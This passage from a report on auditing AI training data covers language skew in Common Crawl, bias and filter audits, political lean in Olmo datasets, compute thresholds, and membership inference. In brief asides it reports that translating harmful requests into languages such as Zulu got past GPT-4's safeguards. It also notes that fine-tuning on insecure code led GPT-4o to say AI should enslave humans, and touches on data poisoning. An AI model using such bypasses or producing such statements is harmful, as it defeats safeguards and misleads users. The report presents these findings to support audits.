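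These are shares of crawled pages, which are a raw material for training, and not shares of the data any frontier model learned from. Burkert and colleagues also warn that languages in non-Latin scripts are probably undercounted because language-labeling software is less reliable for them.

Datasets built for AI can be even more skewed towards English than Common Crawl, where 42% of pages are in English. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) analysed the text datasets on Hugging Face in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. English-only data made up 57% of the volume, and multilingual datasets that include English made up another 30%.

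A long list of languages is weak evidence of good representation. Wilson and colleagues found labels for 7,934 languages on Hugging Face, but 96% of those languages appeared only in multilingual datasets, usually in just a few. Longpre and colleagues found that the number of languages in public datasets had risen over time, but measures of relative representation had not significantly improved since 2013. A developer that advertises support for 1,000 languages should also say how much text it has in each.

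### Whether the crawl or the web is skewed

A shortage of Hindi in Common Crawl could mean that people publish little Hindi online or that the crawler misses it. The crawl's own statistics are not enough to tell which, because, as *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) points out, they describe the pages Common Crawl collected and not the web it samples from.

Estimates of the web's language mix differ widely. *Structural Silence* (2026), a paper on AI and Bengali, cites an estimate that about 49.5% of the web is in English. *WWW State of Multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory that studies languages online, puts English at about 20% and Hindi at 3.8%. Common Crawl's share of English is slightly below the first estimate but twice OBDILCI's, and its share of Hindi is about one nineteenth of OBDILCI's estimate.

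Common Crawl (2024) has said that its data "has always been biased towards English content", and has asked speakers of other languages to suggest websites to crawl. That would work well if pages in those languages are online but haven't been crawled. Otherwise, a developer would have to digitise books, pay people to write, or generate synthetic text.

The shortage is also large in collections made specially for training. "Structural Silence" compares about 30 billion tokens of Bengali in one collection with about 2 trillion of English in another, a ratio of 1 to 67. English has about 5.4 times as many speakers, so it has roughly 12 times as much text per speaker. Different groups built the two collections, so the comparison is only a rough guide to what a frontier developer could gather.

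### Measuring portrayal

To measure how a corpus portrays people, an auditor can count the words that appear near mentions of each group:

association ratio = (share of group A's mentions with the word nearby) ÷ (share of group B's mentions with the word nearby)

If "criminal" appears within ten words of 300 out of 100,000 mentions of one nationality and 100 out of 100,000 mentions of another, the ratio of the two rates is 0.3% ÷ 0.1%, or 3. To measure a sentiment gap, the auditor uses a classifier to score each sentence that mentions either group from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), then subtracts one group's average score from the other's.

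Aylin Caliskan and colleagues introduced a related test in 2017. It uses word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from the company each word keeps:

association of a word = its average similarity to pleasant words − its average similarity to unpleasant words

The auditor compares this score for words or names linked to different groups. The test can detect indirect associations between words that never appear side by side, but its scores are harder to trace back to particular documents.

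A high score on any of these measures is a reason to read the text that produced it. News reports of attacks on a minority are full of violent words, even when the journalist is sympathetic. Comparing groups within a single subject, such as court reports, removes some of the effect of subject matter. The sentiment classifier may also be biased. An auditor can test for this by swapping the group's name in a few thousand sentences and checking whether the scores change.

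### How filters change who is in the data

Cleaning can change the proportions of groups in a corpus even if nobody intends it to. An auditor can measure this with a retention ratio, the share of one group's documents that survive filtering divided by the share of another's. Small differences compound over several filters. If each of five filters keeps 95% of one group's documents and 90% of another's, 77% of the first group's documents survive and 59% of the second's. An auditor should therefore measure retention over the whole process as well as at each step.

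Researchers first documented filtering bias in older corpora. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues studied C4, whose makers had discarded every page that contained a word on a blocklist. The list removed a disproportionate amount of text about gay and lesbian people and text in African American English, much of it harmless. In 2022 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues ran a quality filter like the one used for GPT-3 on American school newspapers. The filter favoured papers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. In 2024 Li Lucy and colleagues compared filters using website owners' descriptions of themselves. Some of the quality filters acted more like topic filters, and language filters could overlook English text from some parts of the world.

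Developers can also use quality scores to decide how many times to repeat a document, as Ai2 did, so a small bias in the scores could become a much larger bias in the training data.

In June 2026, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues published *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, the most detailed recent audit of filters. They searched 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl for sentences that mentioned people's gender or region of origin. They then ran four pre-training filters on the sentences: a list of slurs, a list of sexual words that C4's makers used, and two classifiers for toxic or hateful text. They also tested three guardrails, which are models that check prompts and answers for harmful content once a system is in use.

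The sexual word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of the sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men. All three guardrails showed gaps in the same direction. The slur list instead flagged fewer sentences about transgender people (3.5%) than about cisgender people (5.7%), because it contained no slurs aimed at transgender people.

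Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only among sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the rates don't mean that a filter would delete three quarters of all text about transgender people. If 1,000 sentences mentioned each group and the filters flagged 100 from each, the word list would flag about 77 sentences about transgender people and 48 about cisgender people, or 7.7% and 4.8% of each group's total. But if the filters flagged only 50 sentences about transgender people, the word list's overall rate for them would be about 3.8%, lower than for cisgender people. To measure the effect on a corpus, an auditor needs the flag rate among all sentences.

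The most extreme result, for sentences about Central Americans, has the same limitation. Of the sentences already flagged, the word list flagged 99.3%, while the two classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4%. Some regional groups had only slightly more than 50 sentences, so a few websites could have a large effect on their results.

Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. For example, they would have kept a sentence about how people examine warts, which a toxicity classifier had flagged. These percentages probably exaggerate how often the filters are wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students disagreed with each other on 15% of their decisions.

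The filters also missed harmful text. One guardrail found toxic content or harmful portrayals of people in 2,948 sentences that no filter had flagged. A filter can therefore remove harmless text about a group while missing abuse of the same group, and relaxing the threshold would fix only the first problem.

Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers publish flag rates for different groups alongside their word lists. Another remedy is to compare each document with others from the same place. *Validating and Exploring Large Geographic Corpora* (2024) describes a filter for unusual text that does this, so that it does not treat Swiss German as faulty German. The paper also measures how each cleaning step affects different countries and languages, which is a good model for an audit.

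### Whether biased data produces biased models

The amount of data in a language is a good predictor of how well a model performs in it. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and three AI judges compared the results with the originals. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl. This means that each tenfold increase in share brings roughly the same improvement, whether from 0.001% to 0.01% or from 1% to 10%.

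The correlation does not prove that the data alone causes the difference, because languages with many web pages also tend to get more attention from developers in post-training. The gap between large and small languages has been shrinking with new models, so a developer can partly make up for a language's small share of the training data.

Opinions are harder to compare. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) measured the political leanings of both the data and the models trained on it. The study sampled English documents from six datasets and used language models to label each one left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 in successive stages on Dolma 3 and the three Olmo sets in the table. The older Falcon2 and Pythia models were trained on RefinedWeb and The Pile, respectively.

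| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left ÷ right | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3, main pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Olmo late pre-training mix | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Olmo example conversations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Olmo preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
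| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |

For the last column, the researchers looked at eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. They calculated each dataset's stance on an issue as:

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

The researchers then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, collecting 30 answers to each of 72 versions of every statement. Across the eight issues, the stances in the training data and those of the models had an average correlation of 0.88. Only The Pile's correlation was not statistically significant, partly because Pythia, the model trained on it, gave many invalid answers.

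This evidence is weaker than it looks because the stances in the four pre-training datasets were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. Olmo's answers would probably have matched Falcon2's training data almost as well as Olmo's own. Each correlation was also calculated from only eight points. Ceron and colleagues say they have not shown that changing the data would change the model.

The counts of political documents are also uncertain. The labelling system gave a political label to 14% of neutral news articles in a test. It gave one to only 6% of Dolma 3, so it must make far fewer mistakes on ordinary web pages, but false positives could still account for much of that 6%. The direction of the imbalance is more certain, because the researchers found the same imbalance when they counted articles from left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets in three of the pre-training datasets.

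Experiments that change the training data give better evidence of cause. Graf and colleagues planted text about rival companies and showed that data can shift a model's opinions, at least in small models and on a question where the rest of the data has little influence.

### When post-training changes the result

In Olmo 3, post-training reinforced the political lean of the earlier data. The example conversations used in post-training contained fewer political documents than the pre-training data, but the left-to-right ratio of those documents was 6.28, compared with 1.77 in the pre-training data. Their stance was also significantly stronger on five of the eight issues. An auditor who measured only the pre-training data would have missed the stronger lean in the conversations. The base model already leaned the same way, so post-training was not the source of the lean.

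Post-training can also weaken the link, as clean fine-tuning did in Graf and colleagues' experiment. Ceron and colleagues cite studies in which further training moved models' political answers slightly to the right, and another study in which changing a model's leaning in one language also affected its answers in others.

Post-training sometimes reverses a bias in a model's answers to direct questions but not in its other judgements. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that language models described African Americans favourably when asked about them directly. When the models judged speakers from short texts in African American English, their associations were strongly negative, and they matched the speakers with less prestigious jobs. Training on human feedback could widen this gap between direct answers and indirect judgements. Good results on direct questions are therefore a poor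 reason to ignore a skewed corpus, and auditors should also ask for tests in which the model makes decisions about people.

### Whether balanced data is desirable

A corpus that perfectly represented a prejudiced population would contain all its prejudices. If most people in a country believed a slur about a minority, matching their views would teach the model to repeat it. Giving up on representativeness would have drawbacks too. A model that has never seen the prejudice may fail to recognise it, and leaving out whole communities because of their opinions would also remove their language, history and knowledge of everyday life.

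The problem is smaller if the developer seeks data in proportion to speakers, dialects and subjects, but not false or hateful beliefs in proportion to their popularity. A developer can reasonably want the first without the second. It can include text that contains such beliefs and use post-training to shape how the model responds to them. This is a compromise because post-training does not always work, as the research on dialect suggests.

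Another objection is that balancing makes a model less accurate, because every token of a small language replaces one that might have been more useful. For languages, the loss could be small. Moving 1% of all pages from English to 100 languages as rare as Fijian would remove about a fortieth of the English pages and give each of the other languages about 100 times as much as it has now. If a model's quality in a language follows the logarithm of that language's share, the model would get only slightly worse in English and much better in the small languages. The main obstacle is finding that much good text, since repeating a few bot-written encyclopaedia entries would raise a language's share without teaching the model much.

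Removing text to achieve balance is riskier. Stranisci and colleagues cite research in which filtering out identity terms made a model worse for the people those terms describe. Balance can also be a mistake on factual questions. A corpus with equal numbers of documents affirming and denying the link between smoking and cancer would be less accurate than one that reflected the evidence.

Political neutrality is harder because people disagree about what it would mean. One definition is an equal number of left-leaning and right-leaning documents. In Dolma 3, this would require removing about 44% of the left-leaning documents or using the right-leaning ones 1.77 times as often. Another is to match public opinion, but the developers of a model with users in a hundred countries would have to decide whose opinion to match. The labels also vary by country, since a health policy that counts as left-wing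 in the United States may have support from conservatives in Europe.

A developer could also aim for neutral behaviour and leave the data alone. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", which mainly concern a model's outputs. Aiming for neutral behaviour seems more workable than balancing documents, though people would still disagree about which answers are neutral. One sentence in the June audit claimed that the Democrats were letting in large numbers of foreigners to gain voters. All three guardrails classified it as unsafe, but one of the students wanted to keep it as a political point of view.

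Ceron and colleagues consider real neutrality impossible, because giving every opinion an equal chance would mean including defences of Nazism. They argue for documenting the political make-up of the data so that others can trace a model's behaviour to it. An audit can realistically do this, since an auditor can report the imbalance, how it was measured and how uncertain the measurement is without deciding what the right balance would be.

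### Whether bias belongs in a frontier safety audit

The UK government's guidance treats bias as a frontier safety issue. The argument against this is that frontier safety is mainly about severe harms such as biological attacks or loss of control. Most bias causes smaller harms, many countries already have laws against discrimination, and an auditor with limited time might do better to look for poisoned documents. A broad definition of safety also lets a developer point to good work on bias when its work on weapons risks is poor.

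The objection is partly right about political slant and stereotypes in ordinary conversation, but even these can matter when many people use a model. Ceron and colleagues cite an estimate that about 13% of eligible British voters may have used conversational AI to inform their choice in an election.

This argument applies much less to gaps between languages, because those gaps can weaken safeguards against severe harm. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues found that they could often get past GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. Newer models may resist this better, but developers can only find out by testing in those languages. The representation ratios are easy to calculate once the documents have language labels, and evaluators can use them to choose which languages to test first.

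## Using data volume and variety as rough risk indicators

An auditor can measure how much data a corpus contains, and how varied it is, without knowing what to look for, which they would need to know to search for weapons manuals or measure bias against a group. This makes volume and variety attractive as risk proxies, which are easily measured quantities that stand in for a risk that is hard to measure.

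The UK government calls data volume and variety "simple, reliable predictors of risk". "Simple" is mostly fair, but the same guidance contains a reason to doubt "reliable". It encourages developers to explore data pruning, which it says can improve a system's performance while reducing the amount of data needed. Judged by volume, a pruned dataset would look safer even if it produced a more capable model.

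### Why more data might mean more risk

A model that learns from more text on more subjects can usually do more things, including some that are dangerous if misused. People also rely more on a capable model, so its mistakes can do more damage.

A larger corpus also tends to contain more hazards that nobody has examined. If one document in ten million is dangerous, a corpus of a billion documents contains 100 dangerous ones and one of 10 billion contains 1,000. A filter that catches 98% would miss two in the first and 20 in the second. Adding clean data offers little protection against poisoning, because the number of planted documents an attacker needs barely grows with the corpus.

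Variety makes a model's behaviour harder to predict, because the model can combine what it has learned from different sources. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, call this "derivation". Ten subjects can form 45 pairs, while 100 can form 4,950, too many for an auditor to study individually. A high count is a reason to expect surprises, but it is a poor estimate of how many pairs will be dangerous, because most are harmless.

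Developers also know both quantities before training, when there is no model to test. They have to plan the amount of data to work out how many chips they need and for how long.

### Scaling laws and training compute

The argument that more data brings more ability rests on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted one of this form:

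prediction error = *E* + *A* ÷ *P*^*a* + *B* ÷ *D*^*b*

Here *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model, mostly its weights), and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain however large *P* and *D* became, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. Ten times as much data roughly halves the last term but doesn't change the middle one. A small model therefore gains less and less from extra data.

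Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, depends on both model size and data. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission gives a common estimate:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust its parameters. *D* counts a token each time the model trains on it. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those *P* should be the number in use.

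### Measuring variety

Counting sources is a poor measure of variety, because a corpus with a hundred sources may take nearly everything from one. A better measure is the effective number of sources, which ecologists also use to describe the diversity of species. The auditor first calculates the entropy of the sources' shares, then takes its exponential:

entropy = −(the sum, over all sources, of share × ln(share))

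effective number = *e*^entropy

Four sources with equal shares of 25% have an effective number of 4. If their shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the entropy is about 0.94 and the effective number is about 2.6.

The result depends on whether the auditor measures the stored data or the training mix. Ai2's Dolma 3 has six sources, but the effective number of sources is about 1.6 for the stored data and 2.2 for the training mix.

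The choice of categories matters much more. Web pages make up 76% of the Dolma 3 mix. If an auditor split them into 24 subjects of equal size and counted each as a separate source, the effective number would rise from 2.2 to about 25 without any change to the corpus. Two developers' scores are therefore comparable only if both used the same categories. An auditor should set the categories in advance and calculate separate scores for source, subject, language and format.

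Even a well-designed score does not reflect what the categories contain. A corpus that is 70% news and 10% each of recipes, sport and film reviews has the same score as one that is 70% news and 10% each of virology, explosives and hacking. Small amounts of dangerous material also barely change the score. Suppose a developer with 10 trillion tokens adds 10,000 papers on pathogens, each 10,000 tokens long. They would make up 0.001% of the corpus, and adding them as a new category would raise an effective number of 2.6 by about 0.01%.

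### What links these measures to ability and harm

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) links compute to risk through a chain of three correlations. More compute tends to lower prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater ability, and greater ability tends to bring more risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and the errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5, and compute would explain about a quarter of the variation in risk. Data volume would probably be a worse indicator of risk, because it leaves out the size of the model.

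Heim and Koessler argue that these correlations are imperfect. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, at least for a time. On others, ability seems to appear suddenly. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can cope with an attack. More capable models may make fewer mistakes, but Heim and Koessler say there is too little data to tell whether that outweighs the danger of people relying on them more.

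In a table they call a first-pass ranking, they rate both training compute and the "amount and quality of training data" as having a medium correlation with risk. These ratings are therefore better read as expert judgement than as measurements. The case for variety is weaker still, because they list diversity as one aspect of data quality and say that data quality has no objective or standard measure.

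Better evidence supports a narrower claim, that the amount of data on a subject helps predict a model's ability in that subject. Burkert and colleagues found that models translated better in languages that made up a larger share of Common Crawl. In the Deep Ignorance experiment, removing text about dual-use biology reduced a model's knowledge of that subject, with little effect on general ability.

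The Deep Ignorance experiment also tests total volume as a proxy for risk. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models had the same number of parameters and training tokens, so the formula gives both the same training compute. An auditor who looked only at volume or compute would have rated them equally risky, although the unfiltered model contained much more knowledge of the dangerous subject. The filters removed less than a tenth of the documents, so a score based on broad categories would probably have changed little.

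### How regulators use data and compute

European law relies mainly on compute. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026). The Act then classes the model as posing systemic risk, and the developer must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it from theft.

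The Commission can also designate a model that falls below this threshold. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the "quality or size of the data set", for example in tokens
- training compute, or estimates of the cost, time or energy used
- the types of input and output, with biological sequences as an example
- test results, including the model's autonomy and ability to learn new tasks
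- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

The annex sets no threshold for data size and gives no method for judging data quality. It has no measure of how varied the sources or subjects are, although the types of input give some indication.

Variety has a small role in deciding which models count as general-purpose. The European Commission sets a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models that can generate language, or produce images or video from text. It chose compute partly because it combines model size and data in a single number, but it makes exceptions for narrow models. A model trained on a broad range of text with 10^24 operations is probably general-purpose, while a model trained with the same amount of compute that can only transcribe speech is not.

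The main public figures on data volume come from the EU's training summaries, where providers choose one of three ranges for text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. These ranges are too broad to be very useful. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard compared 11 entries in July 2026 and found six in the top range, five in the middle and none at the bottom. The top range included Grok 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3-3B, an open model with only 3 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^23 operations, less than 2% of the systemic-risk threshold.

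The United States tried a different approach in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The lower threshold sensibly took the content of the data into account, but it didn't cover models for which biological sequences were only a small part of the training data. A model could have used 9 × 10^25 operations, a tenth of them on biological sequences, without having to be reported. It would have used 90 times as much compute on those sequences as a specialist model at the lower threshold.

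Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold suited specialised biological tools. These tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a low threshold could cover many developers. They also thought data quality mattered much more for these tools. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended both reporting thresholds.

Any fixed threshold also becomes dated. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in computing, well within the means of many companies. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold in the coming months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. A review was among the Commission's priorities for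 the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

Raising the threshold would reduce the burden on smaller developers. But better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is an argument for lowering it. The choice depends on whether the threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models of the day or every model above a certain level of danger.

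### Similar volumes, very different models

GPT-6 Astra and Apertus 1.5 both fall in the top range for text. The table uses the formula to compare the Apertus models with two unnamed models that the European Commission gives as examples.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens, including repeats | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's Model C | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
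| Commission's Model G | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Apertus 1.5, smaller version | 8 billion | 19 trillion | 9.1 × 10^23 |
| Apertus 1.5, larger version | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not published | Text alone exceeds 10 trillion | Not published |

Ranking these models by data volume would put Model C first, although it used less than a fiftieth of the compute of the larger Apertus model. It would also put the smaller Apertus model above the larger one, which used nearly eight times as much compute. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, version 1.5 added 4 trillion training tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger one.

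OpenAI has not published GPT-6 Astra's size or training compute, but its hardware gives some idea of the scale. The company described the model's training run as its largest ever, with more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Commission offers a second formula for this kind of information:

compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

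In one example, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and runs at half that speed. At the lower speed, 100,000 chips could do all the computing to train the larger Apertus model in about 40 hours and pass the threshold of 10^25 operations in less than two and a half days. OpenAI's training run almost certainly lasted much longer, so GPT-6 Astra is probably far above the threshold. Apertus is below it, even allowing for the 30% error that the Commission accepts in such estimates.

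Model G shows why an auditor should ask how often training data was repeated. Its developer trained it on 61 billion distinct tokens, each used 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. Developers report the size of the data after processing and before training in the EU template, so Model G would fall near the bottom of the template's middle range. An auditor would need the number of distinct tokens to know how much material there is to check, and the number of training tokens to estimate compute.

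### Low readings that hide risk

A small dataset can substantially change a model's behavior. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes produced harmful advice on unrelated subjects and statements that AI should enslave humans. Adding 6,000 short programs to a frontier corpus would barely change its measured volume or variety.

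Post-training can also greatly improve a model's abilities. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. At the time, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training.

Reinforcement learning makes data volume even harder to interpret. In this kind of post-training, a model attempts tasks and learns from a score, so it generates much of its own training material. Suppose a developer stores 10,000 tasks of 500 tokens each, or 5 million tokens in total. If the model makes 1,000 attempts at each task and writes 10,000 tokens each time, it produces 100 billion tokens, 20,000 times as many as the developer stored. The auditor therefore needs to count tasks, attempts and generated tokens separately. The wording of the tasks alone would reveal little about what the model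 learned. A fault in a scoring rule could affect every attempt at a task, as Anthropic's login-screen tasks showed on a smaller scale.

Distillation can produce a capable model that measures low on both data and compute. For example, a developer might use a teacher model with a trillion parameters to generate a trillion tokens, then train a student with 8 billion parameters on them. Generating the text takes about 2 × 10^24 operations, and training the student takes about 5 × 10^22. Under its guidelines, the European Commission counts both, including the compute used for text that the developer discards, but it excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data that is public. It does not count the teacher's training, which might have taken 10^26 operations or more. The student would be well below the systemic-risk threshold despite having learned from a much more powerful model.

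The variety score can understate the risk of specialist models. A model trained only on viral genomes would have very low subject variety and perhaps a modest amount of data, yet it could be more useful for designing a dangerous virus than a general chatbot trained on a thousand times as much data. Annex XIII's reference to biological sequences would alert the Commission to such a model, but a score that treats all subjects alike would not.

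### Whether data or compute is the better proxy

Gupta and colleagues argue that regulators pay too much attention to model size and compute, and should also consider the size and content of the training data. They suggest that even a model with several trillion parameters might never be able to reason about chemical weapons if it had learned only from Shakespeare. They expect extra parameters to help a model most while it is learning to produce fluent output, and better data to do more after that to make its answers correct.

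Their experiments support only part of this argument. When models had to outline the right object in a picture, UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7, while PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. In another comparison, image-recognition models improved from 81.8% to 84.4% accuracy in less than a year, while the computation they needed fell by 42%. This second result has limited relevance to training thresholds, because the computation figure appears to measure the work of processing one image, not of training the model.

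These are good examples of small or efficient models doing well on particular tasks. But they compare models with different designs, not the same model trained on different amounts of data, so they give little support for using dataset size as an alternative proxy. Gupta and colleagues also warn that large models can reproduce harmful material that makes up a negligible part of their data. That is a strong reason to examine content, and a reason not to rely heavily on total volume.

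Heim and Koessler prefer compute, mainly because it is practical to measure. A cloud company can confirm how many chips a developer used, and for how long, without seeing the model or its data. Token counts depend on the tokenizer, and checking them requires access to the developer's files or logs. Compute is also harder to reduce without making the model less capable, whereas a developer can sometimes remove poor data and improve the model.

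The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also used compute to choose which systems to evaluate in its first year. It said it could use the correlation between compute and ability to identify the most advanced systems, but acknowledged that this method was imperfect and could miss others.

Compute seems the better choice for a regulator choosing which models to examine first, but it is much less helpful to an auditor who already has a corpus and needs to know where to look. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute does not indicate data quality. Two models trained with the same compute could also have learned from data on entirely different subjects. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as an initial filter, then use model evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs. Data volume and variety should also serve only as an initial filter.

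### When a reading should trigger scrutiny

A fixed limit on data volume would be nearly useless for frontier models because almost all of them would exceed it. Changes from one model's corpus to the next are more informative. If the developer has kept its categories and tokenizer the same, these changes can show where earlier checks may no longer be enough.

| Change since the last full audit | Extra scrutiny |
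|---|---|
| The corpus has grown by half | Draw new samples and measure again how much the filters miss |
| The developer has added a language, a type of media or a large supplier | Test the filters on that material before relying on their earlier results |
| The model trains on more tokens about a hazardous subject, including repeats | Ask specialists to review the material, and plan tests of the model's knowledge |
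| The variety of subjects has risen sharply | Find out which subjects caused the rise, and look for dangerous combinations |
| The developer has added many more reinforcement-learning tasks or a new teacher model | Examine the scoring rules, or test the teacher for faults |

The figure of a half is a judgement, and a developer could reasonably choose another. The developer should choose it before measuring, since it might otherwise be tempted to set the limit just above the result. The token count for each hazardous subject is probably the most useful entry, because there is better evidence that subject-specific data predicts ability. But it is harder to measure than the total, because the auditor needs a good classifier.

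A false alarm from one of these triggers takes up some staff time, but missing a dangerous model could be far worse, so developers should always run other checks, even when a reading is low. Suppose that 20 out of 100 models are dangerous, and that a proxy flags 16 of them along with 24 of the 80 harmless ones. The proxy would help, since 40% of the flagged models would be dangerous, compared with 20% overall. But four of the 60 unflagged models would also be dangerous, and a 1 in 15 chance is much too high if the harm could be catastrophic.

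The risky models that data volume and variety fail to flag will tend to be distilled models, specialist models and models that owe much of their ability to post-training. If low volume and variety exempted a model from testing, developers would also have a reason to keep them low, for example by training on another model's output instead of a larger corpus.

The EU's rules treat training compute as an initial indicator of systemic risk. The European Commission explains that a developer whose model passes the compute threshold can argue that it lacks the abilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Auditors should treat data volume the same way. They should look more closely when the volume is high, though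 they may find nothing wrong, and they should not assume that a low volume means low risk.

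## Checking a developer's account without seeing the data

Outsiders rarely see the training files, but they can test some claims about the data by using the model, because training changes what it predicts and writes. The effect of any one document is usually hard to detect. A developer that cooperates can provide much stronger evidence while keeping its data private.

### How membership inference works

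Membership inference is a way to test, from a model's behaviour, whether its developer used particular data to train it. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training makes its predictions slightly better on the text it has seen. The tester therefore starts with a score for how well the model predicts a document:

loss = −(average, over the document's tokens, of ln(probability the model gave that token))

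A low loss is weak evidence that a text was in the training data, because any model predicts simple text well. A variant called Min-K% averages the loss over only the least predictable tokens, such as the hardest 20%, where having trained on the text should make the most difference.

To interpret a score, the tester needs a comparison set of similar documents that were definitely not in the training data. The tester then picks a threshold. If 1% of the comparison documents pass it, the false-positive rate is 1%. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of training documents that pass. Researchers also report the AUC, the chance that a random training document gets a more suspicious score than a random outside document. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

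False positives add up here as they do when a classifier searches a corpus. If a developer used 100 of a publisher's 1,000 papers, a test with a true-positive rate of 15% and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 15 papers correctly and 9 wrongly.

### Why early results were misleading

Researchers reported good results for membership tests on large models in 2023 and 2024, but many of them had built their comparison sets after the models came out. One such set, WikiMIA, treated Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as training data and pages about events after 2022 as outside data. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that a simple classifier could separate the two groups without using the model. By looking only at which words appeared, it found 94.7% of the "training" pages at a 5% false-positive rate, while the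 best published membership test found 43.2%.

Their programs beat the best published results on all eight test sets they examined. Narrowing the gap in dates reduced the problem but did not remove it. Among the scientific papers they compared, those from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a term from one conference's template. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) also found strong differences between the two groups in six test sets.

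Differences in style can also hide real training data. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on real conversations between patients and doctors, then compared those conversations with similar ones written by ChatGPT. The scores made the ChatGPT conversations look more like training data, although the model had not trained on them, probably because they were simpler and easier to predict. A tester who relied on those scores would have wrongly cleared the developer of training on the real conversations.

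Fairer tests give more modest results. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters on random subsets of one dataset. For each attack they used 128 of these as reference models, some trained with a given document and some without it, to learn how the loss on that document differed between the two groups. No outsider could afford to train that many copies of a frontier model. Even so, the AUC stayed below 70% under typical training conditions and was only 55% for the largest model.

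*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that the signal is weak because a model trained only once on each document in a huge corpus may retain little of any one document, and because outside documents often share phrases with training documents. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 62% to 74%. Documents that a developer repeats several times because of their quality should therefore be easier to detect.

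### A statistical framework with error control

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, published in November, combine weak evidence from many passages and documents. Their method has four steps:

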